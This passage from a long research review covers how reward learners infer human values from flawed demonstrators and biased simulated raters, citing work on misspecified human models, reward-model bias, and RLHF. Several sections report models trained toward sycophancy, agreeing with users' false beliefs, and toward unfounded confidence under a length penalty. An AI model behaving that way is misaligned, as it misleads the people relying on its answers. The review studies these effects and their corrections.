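The learner in the first column assigned a probability of only 1 in 125,000 to three informed repeats in a row. That is a warning sign, but it doesn't show in the learner's answer. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the behavior, so the low probability cancels out and the answer looks the same as before. A designer who also records the probability the learner assigned to each walk could tell that something is missing from the population, though not what.

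### What flawed behavior reveals

The effect of a missing flaw depends partly on how much a learner that understood the flawed behavior could have learned from it. Chan and colleagues measured this in 20 random worlds, each with 10 states and two actions per state. Three of the states had rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. A simulated agent took 3, 15 or 30 steps, and an exact Bayesian learner then calculated a probability for each reward function. The researchers scored the learner by log loss.

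The researchers began by telling the learner exactly which flaw the agent had and how strong it was. With enough data, every type of flaw except loss aversion had at least one setting that led to better inference than perfect planning did, although they had expected perfect planners to be the easiest to learn from. With 30 steps, inference was best with optimism at ω = 3.16, followed by the illusion of control at n = 0.1 (where the agent underestimates its control) and noisy choice at β = 10. These are the best settings of each type, so they show only that a flaw can help. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

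This happens because a perfect planner often does the same thing under many different reward functions. One of Chan and colleagues' proofs uses a choice between an act worth nothing and one worth some positive whole number. A perfect planner always takes the second act, so its choices never reveal the number. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes it 73 percent of the time if it is worth 1, 88 percent if it is worth 2 and 95 percent if it is worth 3. Someone who watches enough of these choices can work out the number from how often the agent mistakenly takes the worthless act.

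Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. The driver wants to merge into a lane that contains two slower cars, and plans a few steps ahead, acts, then plans again. The four possible reward functions differ only in how much the driver cares about keeping up speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars under all four, but one who plans only three or five steps ahead goes off the road to overtake the front car if speed matters enough.

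| | Plans 3 steps ahead | Plans 5 steps ahead | Plans 7 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Similarity of inferred reward to true reward | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Reward earned by following the inferred reward | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

The log loss and the information gained come from a Bayesian learner. The last two rows come from a method that gives a single best estimate, and the best possible score in those rows is 1. A learner that considers the four reward functions equally likely starts with a log loss of 1.386. Its loss is still close to that after it watches the driver who plans seven steps ahead, so it learns almost nothing from that driver. The other two losses are almost exactly what would result if the driver who plans three steps ahead behaved one way under two of the reward functions and another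 way under the other two, and the driver who plans five steps ahead behaved differently under only one. Even the most informative driver, the one who plans three steps ahead, therefore leaves the learner with about two candidate reward functions.

That driver also leaves the road, so this doesn't justify copying flawed behavior. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might learn to act shortsightedly on purpose when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but they haven't tested this with real people.

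### Treating every flaw as noise

All these gains depend on the learner knowing the flaw. Chan and colleagues next had the learner treat every agent as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between the flaws. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its prior.

A learner can do worse than uniform guessing because log loss penalizes confident errors. A learner that assigns equal probability to all 64 reward functions has a log loss of 4.16. If it becomes so sure of a wrong answer that it gives the true reward function a probability of 1 in 1,000, its loss rises to 6.9.

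For example, one of the grids of ice and holes has one reward near the bottom and another near the top. An agent that plans at most four steps ahead can take account only of the bottom reward, so it goes there even if the top one is much larger. A Boltzmann-rational agent would go there only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so a learner that assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the bottom reward is not much smaller. A learner trained on a mix of perfect planners and noisy agents, but no shortsighted ones, would reach the same conclusion.

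The learner doesn't need a perfect model to avoid this. In many cases, assuming the right type of flaw with the wrong setting led to much better inference than assuming Boltzmann-rationality. Confusing the two kinds of myopia, a low discount factor and a short horizon, also did less harm than treating myopia as noise. This suggests that adding another type of flaw to the mix helps more than adding many finely spaced strengths of a type it already has. But Chan and colleagues add that a learner needs a precise model to learn more from a flawed agent than from a perfect planner.

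### Small errors in the model

A learner makes a large error if it assumes a person is noisy when they are shortsighted. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model of a person leads to a nearly correct reward function. Their learner picks the reward parameters θ that make the person's demonstrations most probable. They measure the error in the learner's model by the KL divergence between the person's policy and the policy the model predicts.

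Their first theorem is discouraging. It applies to any world with a continuous range of acts, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model. Some possible person always has a policy as close to the model as one likes in every state, but the squared error in θ for that person is more than half the largest possible.

The example amounts to a slider with positions from 0 to 1. A person with θ near 0 prefers low positions, and one with θ near 1 prefers high positions. Suppose someone with θ near 0 is also oddly drawn to a tiny stretch of the slider right next to 1. The learner sees a single choice, at 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. The stretch can be so narrow that the person hardly ever chooses from it, so the person's policy stays close to the model.

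The second theorem is more encouraging:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E_s[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ* is the true value and θ̃ is the inferred one. The person's policy is π*, and π̃ is the policy the model predicts for θ*. The average on the left is over the datasets the person might produce, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits. The theorem requires both policies to be strongly *log-concave* in θ, and c measures how strongly log-concave they are. Roughly, this means that if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again.

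The learner picks the θ that fits best. If the model is close to the person's policy at θ*, then θ* fits almost as well as the learner's choice. Log-concavity means that the fit gets steadily worse farther from that choice, so θ* must be close to it. Because the bound is on the squared error in θ, reducing the model's error to a quarter only halves the bound on the error itself.

The two theorems are compatible because the first fixes a dataset and constructs a person to go with it, while the second fixes a person and averages over the data that this person would produce. In the slider example, almost all the person's choices are outside the tiny stretch, so the average error is small. The attraction also breaks log-concavity, because it appears only when θ is close to 0 and suddenly makes positions next to 1 far more likely.

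Ordinary behavior can break log-concavity too. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is the best move if one reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could get a very bad inference without knowing it.

They also derive bounds for particular flaws. If a person has false beliefs about what acts lead to, the KL divergence is at most

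2|A| · R_max / (1 − γ)² · Δ

where |A| is the number of acts, R_max the largest possible reward and Δ the largest error in the person's beliefs. With five acts, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.98, the formula multiplies Δ by 25,000. That is far too loose to reassure anyone, so the experiments are better evidence.

In three small grids, simulated agents chose between a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping point worth 1, with lava to avoid on the way. Moves went in the wrong direction 30 percent of the time. Some agents underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too steeply. The learner inferred the goal's value by assuming that the agents' planning was noisy but otherwise optimal. In all three grids, small differences between an agent's policy and the learner's model of it led to small errors in the inferred value.

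Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Some agents misjudged the power of their thrusters, and others hadn't finished learning the game.

Finally, they recorded 10 people playing and trained a network to imitate their combined play. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then changed the learner's model in steps, from a near-optimal player to this imitation. The learner's error in inferring the pad's position fell as its model came closer to the imitation.

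This result matters because nobody designed these players' flaws. But the learner had only one number to infer, and each change moved its model directly toward the right answer. A designer who adds a plausible flaw to a population doesn't know whether it will do the same. The researchers also merged the 10 players into one, so the test can't show what happens when people have different flaws.

### Good predictions with the wrong values

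Steinhardt and Evans argued in 2017 that a designer can't rely on bad predictions to reveal a missing flaw. Their example is a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work is right on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but small errors elsewhere in it could make it less accurate than the first model.

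Those errors can be small when measured by log loss. Suppose the first model gives boring work a probability of 99 percent every day. Its total loss over the 100 days is 5.6, most of it from the last day. If the second model gives the person's actual behavior a probability of 94 percent each day, its total loss is 6.2. A comparison based on prediction would then choose the first model, even though it doesn't capture the purpose of the work.

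Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect a closer look at how the person works to reveal the goal, but they point to a precedent in language modeling. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, but models that used trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated language as a simple sequence. Shah and colleagues later gave a more direct example with an experiment in which the best predictor of behavior had inferred almost worthless rewards.

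Steinhardt and Evans also tested a learner whose model of a person left out her flaw. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One learner assumes that she plans perfectly apart from random error. The other also allows for hyperbolic discounting. After she has waited six days, the first learner assigns a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort it takes. When she finishes it, that learner infers that her choices were mostly random, and its estimate of the task's value returns to about where it started. The second learner never assigns a high probability to the task being worth less than the effort.

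Leaving out the flaw therefore did the most harm while there was still time to help Alice. An assistant that acted on day six might have removed the task from her calendar. The data that corrected the mistake left the learner with little more information about her than it had at the start.

Other omissions can have similar effects. If a learner's model wrongly treats an action as possible for someone, the learner may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid it. If the model leaves out forgetting, the learner may infer that someone who keeps resetting a forgotten password enjoys doing so.

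Changing the person's circumstances doesn't always help either. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts the same behavior. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that accurate prediction is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning what people value. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) raises the related problem that behavior doesn't fully determine an agent's picture of the world either, so several different acts may remain possible when conditions change.

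### Which errors are always safe

Hong and colleagues' bound concerns average error and depends on a condition that is hard to check. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the planner can never mislead the learner, whatever the true reward function is and however much data the learner has. Their stricter standard requires the inferred reward function to rank every policy in the same order as the true one, while their weaker standard requires only that both have the same best policies.

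| The learner assumes | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies must be right | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rationality | Any demonstrator who sometimes tries every act and most often takes the best one | Only a wrong β |
| Perfect planning | None | None |

The first result explains why the Boltzmann model can be a good default. A learner that uses it finds the best policies even if the person's errors don't follow its formula, as long as the best action is still the person's most common one in every state. Neither Alice nor the person who imagines a cupboard meets that condition.

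A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact and also considers demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about a task's goal. In that case, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the one the demonstrator was acting on, but no number of demonstrations removes the remaining error.

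Skalse and Abate prove that neither model tolerates even a small error in the discount factor or in what actions lead to, and these are the errors that matter most for simulated demonstrators. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. With either error, the learner can't guarantee that its reward function differs from the true one by less than 0.5.

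A small error in the discount factor can matter a lot. Suppose a reward function gives 910 for every move onto a certain square and −1,000 for every move off it. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 values this pair of rewards at 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so it can add the pair to its inferred reward function without changing any of its predictions. But someone with a discount factor of 0.90 would value the pair at 10, which may be more than all the other rewards at stake. Scaling up both rewards would make the error larger.

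This seems to contradict Chan and colleagues' finding that the right type of flaw with the wrong setting often works well. But their learner chose among a short list of modest reward functions, which left little room for huge rewards that almost cancel out, whereas Skalse and Abate's guarantees must cover every reward function. A prior that makes extreme rewards unlikely might prevent many of these failures, but Skalse and Abate leave most of the analysis of such priors to future work.

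Skalse and Abate also disagree with Hong and colleagues about how to measure the error. Suppose that going left is worth 0.01 more than going right to one person and 0.01 less to another. With β = 1, the first person goes left 50.25 percent of the time and the second 49.75 percent. Hong and colleagues would call the two reward functions very close because their values are nearly the same, while Skalse and Abate would call them opposites because they rank the two actions in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use reward functions close to zero to prove that tiny changes in behavior can lead to the largest possible error, but they concede that people are unlikely to care so little about everything.

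In their paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate prove that even a learner with the right model of a hyperbolic discounter generally can't identify the best policy by observing the discounter's behavior. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. With the discounting parameter k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 from home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent would rather go home.

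A second reward function assigns about −0.33 to buying a membership and −1 to exercising, with no benefits. At the gym, exercising is again worth −1. A sophisticated discounter with Boltzmann noise at β = 1 behaves the same way under both reward functions: it buys a membership 39 percent of the time and, once it has one, exercises 27 percent of the time. But seen from home, joining and exercising is worth 1 under the first reward function and −0.83 under the second, so the learner can't tell from any amount of observation whether to encourage the agent to exercise.

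Exponential discounting prevents this problem because moving one step closer multiplies the value of every later reward by the same factor. The value a person places on exercising when at the gym therefore determines the value they place on it from home, which isn't true under hyperbolic discounting. Chan and colleagues' flawed agents revealed more than perfect planners about which of 64 reward functions they had, but a flaw can still leave the learner with more candidates when it must consider all possible reward functions.

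### What a broader mix costs

Adding a flaw to the mix can protect the learner from a confident mistake, but it can also make the learner less certain of the right answer. Suppose a designer gives a new flaw 1 percent of the population and keeps the existing mix for the other 99 percent. If nobody has that flaw, an exact learner's average log loss rises by at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. The limit is 0.11 for a 10 percent share and 0.69 for a 50 percent share.

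The harm from leaving out a flaw that people do have has no such limit, because the learner may assign their true reward function a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Giving the flaw a small share of the mix therefore does little harm if people lack it and protects against a much larger error if they have it. In the donut example, three informed repeats were enough for the benefit to outweigh the harm.

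Adding a flaw to the mix helps only if some behavior can distinguish it from the explanations already there. Suppose a designer adds Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner, which seeks the worst outcome, in the same numbers as perfect planners, and makes every reward function as likely as its negative. Each act is then equally good evidence that the person wants something and that they want to avoid it. The learner can never tell which, and the average loss reaches the full 0.69. If the reversed planner has a 1 percent share instead, the learner can become at most 99 percent sure of what the person wants.

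## Reward models trained on simulated raters

Most of the demonstrators described so far walk, drive or wait, but reward models learn from people who compare answers. A designer can simulate these raters too, with flaws such as a bias toward long answers. A reward model trained only on the simulated choices learns to score answers as the average rater would, including the effects of the flaws. If the simulator also records which answer each rater really preferred, a model can learn to correct the choices.

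### The average rater

Suppose raters compare a short true answer with a long false one. Careful raters pick the true answer 90 percent of the time. Length-biased raters pick it only 20 percent of the time, although they want true answers as much as anyone. If a share x of the raters is biased, the true answer wins this fraction of the comparisons:

0.9 · (1 − x) + 0.2 · x = 0.9 − 0.7x

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap that best fits a win rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)):

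| Biased raters | True answer wins | Score gap in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | +2.20 |
| 30% | 69% | +0.80 |
| 57% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 48% | −0.08 |
| 100% | 20% | −1.39 |

Collecting more comparisons makes these estimates more precise but doesn't change the values they converge to. The sign flips at 57 percent rather than 50 because careful raters favor the true answer more strongly than biased raters favor the false one.

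Random errors, by contrast, shrink the gap but don't reverse it unless raters flip more than half their choices. If every rater in the 30 percent population also flipped a quarter of their choices by accident, the true answer would win 59.5 percent of the time and the gap would shrink from 0.80 to 0.38.

### When the simulator records the true preference

In that example, every rater wants the true answer. A model trained on the recorded preferences would rank that answer first whatever the mix. But it would learn this from the designer's record, and the raters' choices would add nothing. The choices become useful when raters want different things.

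Suppose both answers are true, and half the raters of each kind prefer the short one. Careful raters pick the answer they prefer 90 percent of the time. Length-biased raters always pick the long answer if they prefer it, and pick the short one only 20 percent of the time if they prefer that. A model that learns to predict the recorded preference from a single choice should arrive at these probabilities:

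| The rater picks | Probability that the rater prefers it, 30% biased | Probability that the rater prefers it, 60% biased |
|---|---|---|
| The long answer | 75% | 65% |
| The short answer | 91% | 92% |

The model treats a choice of the long answer as weaker evidence of preference, and weaker still when more raters are biased. It treats a choice of the short answer as reliable in both populations, because no biased rater picks the short answer without preferring it. As with the donut shops, the population shares set by the designer determine how readily the model treats a choice as a mistake.

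### Simulated teachers for robots and language models

Early simulators of flawed raters served mainly to test learning methods. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, simulated teachers for robots that learn by showing someone two short clips of their behavior and asking which is better. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as the first benchmark of its kind. Besides a perfect teacher, it has five others:

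- The noisy teacher chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1.
- The mistaken teacher finds the better clip, then gives the opposite answer 10 percent of the time.
- The myopic teacher multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip.
- The skipping teacher refuses to answer if neither clip is good enough.
- The equal teacher declares a tie if the clips are nearly as good as each other.

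With this kind of myopia, the teacher gives less weight to rewards earlier in the clip. A reward ten steps before the end counts for only 35 percent of its value, so the teacher prefers a clip that earned 2 on its last step to one that earned 5 ten steps earlier.

The learner receives only the choices. Lee and colleagues use the true reward to score the finished robot, on two walking tasks and two in which a robot arm handles objects. The two leading methods of the time did fairly well with teachers who answered correctly, skipped or declared ties, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. Given enough answers, random mistakes don't reverse the order of two clips, but the number of questions was limited, so there were probably too few correct answers to outweigh the wrong ones. With a four-legged robot, teachers who skipped questions or declared ties were more useful than the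 perfect teacher, who always chose. Each experiment used one teacher with one flaw, so none tested a mix.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built 13 simulated raters of language-model answers by prompting several models in different ways, then flipped a quarter of the choices at random. A thousand comparisons cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with people about as often as people agree with each other, but it was too consistent, and experiments that relied on it could give different results from experiments with people. The results differed most on over-optimization, where training keeps raising the reward model's score after the answers have stopped improving. The flips made the raters more varied by adding random noise, but nobody specified what systematic biases the 13 raters should have, or in what proportions.

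Neither simulator seems to have a single successor. *RIME* (2024) still used teachers from B-Pref. With language models, developers have gone further and let models do the rating. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant response to the shortage of human labels. The newer studies of flawed raters also focus more on systematic bias.

### One number for a rater's reliability

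A learner can allow for flawed raters by measuring how reliable they are, without identifying their flaws. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tests this by fitting the rationality level β separately for each kind of feedback instead of setting it to 1. The simulated people in its experiments move around grids of colored tiles. They first give feedback on four known reward functions, five times each, which the learner uses to fit β. They then give five pieces of feedback on an unknown reward function, which the learner must pick from 1,000 candidates.

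The experiments include myopic people who give three kinds of feedback. In demonstrations, they plan their route with a low discount factor. In comparisons, they discount the rewards along each path before adding them up. They apply the same discount when they give stop signals, which mark the point at which the robot should halt. Fitting β clearly helped with demonstrations and comparisons, but the improvement for stop signals was slight and not statistically significant. Severe myopia also limited how much any learner could learn from comparisons, even one that knew the exact bias.

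Combining two biases, myopia and attention to the single best moment, gave a similar result for demonstrations. With β set to 1, the learner lost 37 percent of the reward it could have gained over acting at random. It lost 11 percent with a fitted β and 5 percent with exact knowledge of both biases, although these two figures are too uncertain to tell apart. Fitting β didn't help with optimists, because their errors varied too much between reward functions for a single number to describe.

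Overestimating β is especially harmful because it makes an ordinary slip look almost impossible under the true reward function. If someone picks an option worth 2 less to them than the alternative, a learner with β = 5 gives that choice a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

However, a positive β can stretch or shrink a score gap but can't reverse it. When 60 percent of raters have the length bias, raters overall pick the true answer 48 percent of the time, and the best-fitting nonnegative β is 0. The learner would then ignore these comparisons, which is better than learning the wrong order but discards the careful raters' information.

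The study also included seven real people, who demonstrated routes using slippery controls and answered easier comparison questions. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations but made no difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request.

### Raters who misunderstand the robot

The same study suggests that false beliefs about how moves work should affect demonstrations but not comparisons of finished paths, because the rater of a finished path has nothing to predict. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) describes raters whose false beliefs do affect their ratings. In its example, a robot vacuum cleaner avoids the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating, even after it has cleaned every room it can.

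In their model, raters work out what they would expect the robot to do, given their own wishes and their own beliefs about the robot. They then rate it by how well it matches that expectation:

rating = top rating · (π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n)

Here π is the policy the rater expects the robot to follow, and the a's and s's are the actions the robot took and the states it took them in. If the rater expected the robot's two moves with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and the top rating is 5, the robot gets a rating of √(0.9 · 0.4) · 5 = 3. Gong and Zhang's method, GeReL, searches for the rewards and beliefs that together best explain a set of ratings.

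The first simulated raters believed that the command for "up" moved the robot down and that the command for "down" moved it up. The grid had one good corner and one bad one. GeReL recovered the right pattern of rewards, while a version of it that treated the raters' beliefs as correct learned the opposite pattern.

In a user study, people watched a robot fetch coffee, sometimes in the rain. It could carry an umbrella, but then it might spill the coffee. Twelve people rated a humanoid robot and twelve rated a simpler mobile robot that did the same things. The researchers had set the humanoid to spill less while holding an umbrella, but people expected it to spill more (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale). They also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). From ratings of seven demonstrations, GeReL correctly inferred this greater concern, while the version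 that assumed people's beliefs about the robots were correct inferred the reverse.

This is rare evidence of a false belief held by real people misleading a reward learner, but it comes from 24 people, and the inferred preferences were checked only against their answers to a questionnaire. Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't apply to their method, because the method fixes how raters reason and infers only what they believe and want. They concede that more than one combination of beliefs and rewards may still fit the same ratings.

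### Giving less weight to choices that look biased

Horter and colleagues let β vary from one choice to the next. Their raters answer questions that often lead people into well-known errors. In the Linda problem, for instance, people read about a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judge her more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Each question has a sound answer and a biased one, and the standard training set favors the biased one by 3 to 1.

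The sound answer therefore wins 25 percent of the time, for a gap of −1.10, and no fixed positive β can reverse the sign. Horter and colleagues ask a language model to judge how likely it is that the chosen answer reflects a bias. They call this probability D and set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

where θ is the threshold at which a choice starts to lose most of its weight and k is how sharply that happens. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. When biased choices outnumber sound ones by 3 to 1, the sound answer gets the higher score only if β is more than three times as high for the sound choices. In this case it is 20 times as high. Because the judge looks at the chosen answer and not only at the question, a sound choice on a tempting question keeps its weight.

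The researchers then trained a language model against each reward model and counted its sound answers to new questions covering 29 biases. Before training, the model gave the sound answer 42.4 percent of the time.

| Biased choices per sound choice | Sound answers, β fixed at 1 | Sound answers, β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The values in the middle column depend on which answer scores higher. When the choices are evenly split, the two answers score the same, and training changes the model only a little. At 3 to 1, a quarter of the choices still favor the sound answer, but the trained model almost never gives it, because training rewards the higher-scoring answer and doesn't reproduce the proportions in the data.

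The correction works only where the judge recognizes the error. For the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85 percent of the time, the share of sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it detected less than 55 percent of the time, the share rose by at most 1 point. The method also uses some ground-truth labels. The researchers used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct judges that pointed the wrong way, and they chose the values of k and θ that best separated sound answers from biased ones.

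These questions have right answers, so it is easy to call a choice a mistake. But a rater who picks the longer of two good answers may enjoy detail, and a judge that marks that choice as biased is making what Armstrong calls a normative assumption. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but argue that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found people less rational.

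### Correcting many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

Frankel and colleagues measure a bias by comparing a model that rates many answers (the teacher) with people who rate a few of the same ones, so no judge has to recognize the bias. In their simulation, an answer's true score is a weighted sum of 20 features. The teacher uses slightly wrong weights, all shifted in one fixed direction, as they would be if it overvalued length. The learner gets 5,000 labels from this teacher and 50 trusted ones.

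On the 50 shared comparisons, the method calculates how differently the two sets of labels would change the reward model, and it applies a fraction a of that difference as a correction. A full correction removes the teacher's bias on average, but it also brings in all the random error of a small sample. With plenty of teacher labels, the best compromise is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the teacher's bias, n the number of trusted labels and S the random error per trusted label that the teacher's labels can't cancel out. If S is 4 and n is 50, a bias of 0.2 calls for a third of the correction and a bias of 0.8 for 89 percent. ABC-Align estimates the best setting as it trains. In the simulation, it nearly matched training on the teacher's labels alone when the teacher was accurate, and it got worse only gradually as the bias grew.

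Frankel and colleagues then turned to real human comparisons. In most of these tests they created the teacher by flipping human choices at random, which they acknowledge is noise and not bias. They also tried other reward models as teachers, whose disagreements with people were mostly about style, such as length and formatting. People supplied 5 percent of the labels, and the last three columns show how often the trained model agreed with human choices it hadn't seen:

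| Teacher agrees with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

The teacher in the last row was an untrained network, which should contain no information about people's preferences, yet ABC-Align still beat the human labels alone by 5 points. Some of the gain in the other rows may therefore come from something other than what the teacher had learned.

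ABC-Align treats human choices as correct, so it can correct only the biases that the teacher doesn't share with people. If both overvalue length equally, the comparison shows no difference and the method makes no correction.

### How a slight bias becomes a strong habit

A score gap of −0.08 looks too small to matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a gap like this into a strong habit. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In their analysis, training at strength s changes the probability of each answer y according to its score r(y):

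P_trained(y) ∝ P_original(y) · exp(s · r(y))

Suppose a model gives the long false answer 20 percent of the time before training, and 60 percent of the raters are length-biased. Training at s = 10 raises the rate of false answers to 36 percent, and stronger training at s = 50 raises it to 93 percent. If only half the raters were biased, training at s = 10 would instead cut the rate to 3 percent.

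Raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers determine whether a reward model favors sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices, agreeing answers get the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of the choices favor them. The average log-odds can favor one kind of answer even when the other wins more comparisons. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of nine corrections, but only 1 percent with a tenth, excellent correction. It wins 54 percent overall, yet its score is 0.09 below the corrections' average.

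Collecting opinions from both sides of an issue doesn't remove this bias, because raters who favor answers that agree with the user will reward opposite answers for users with opposite views. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, but they haven't tested this.

The researchers tested how often public reward models favor sycophantic answers, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question, they generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic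 on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less sycophantic on the rest.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for every answer that agrees with a mistaken user, just large enough to stop such answers from becoming more common. In the length example, the penalty on the false answer would be 0.08. They prove that this changes the rest of training as little as possible, but they haven't tried it, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

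### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a length penalty of this kind. They trained a small language model against a public reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (word fragments). With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Without the penalty, training left both confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change.

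Lamparth and colleagues point out that hedging takes words and that reward models tend to favor answers that sound confident. Under a length penalty, leaving out hedges can therefore raise the reward both by shortening the answer and by making it sound more confident. A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. In 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. But sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

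The usual tests can miss such side effects because they score a reward model on a fixed set of answers, while training leads the language model to write different ones. In the experiment, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction that succeeds, one that shifts the pressure to another bias and one that goes too far can all get identical scores on a fixed set, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in it. They recommend examining what the model writes after training and measuring several biases, including ones the correction doesn't target. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting the pressure elsewhere.

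This check is easier to run with simulated raters than with human ones, provided the simulator can also score new answers by the raters' true preferences. But the result depends on which flaws the simulated raters have. If their only flaw is length bias, none of them rewards unfounded confidence, so a length penalty may look harmless in the simulation but still make the model overconfident when the ratings come from people.

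## Choosing the mix for real people

The shares in the examples so far, such as the 25 walkers in 100 who imagine a cupboard, were invented. A designer training a learner for real people would naturally start by estimating the shares from a record of what people do.

### Watching people learn from feedback

We can learn surprisingly little from such records about people who misread the results of their own choices. Biechy and colleagues study a user who repeatedly picks one of several options, such as restaurants, each with a fixed probability of turning out well. The user starts with a belief about each option's success rate and updates it by Bayes' rule after every visit. Before each visit, the user draws a random guess at each success rate from those beliefs and picks the option with the highest guess. This procedure, known as Thompson sampling, makes the user try uncertain options early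 and settle on good ones later.

A biased user follows the same procedure but misperceives some results. This user sees a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ therefore seems to succeed at the rate

ν = u · μ + v · (1 − μ)

In one simulation, u was 0.75 and v was 0.15. Four options that succeeded 20, 50, 60 and 35 percent of the time seemed to succeed 27, 45, 51 and 36 percent of the time. An unbiased user would behave exactly the same way if these apparent rates were the true ones.

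The proof goes round by round. The two users start with the same beliefs, so they have the same chance of picking any given option. Whichever option they pick, they also have the same chance of perceiving a success. Their updated beliefs therefore have the same probability distribution, and so do their choices in every later round.

An observer who sees only the choices therefore can't improve on the prior, however many choices they see. Biechy and colleagues trained several classifiers on simulated choices, and none did better than chance. One of their test cases had u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, which makes the best option look like the worst. This user tends to settle on the option that fails most often, and their choices look just like those of a user in another setting who has found the best option.

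Watching more people doesn't necessarily help. If many users face the same options, a designer might learn from their combined behavior what those options are like, and then which users are biased. But if the options can vary freely between users, a biased population can look like an unbiased one. The designer then needs information beyond the users' choices to count the biased ones. In the simulations, an observer who also saw the true results could tell the two kinds of user apart.

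### Making an option fail on purpose

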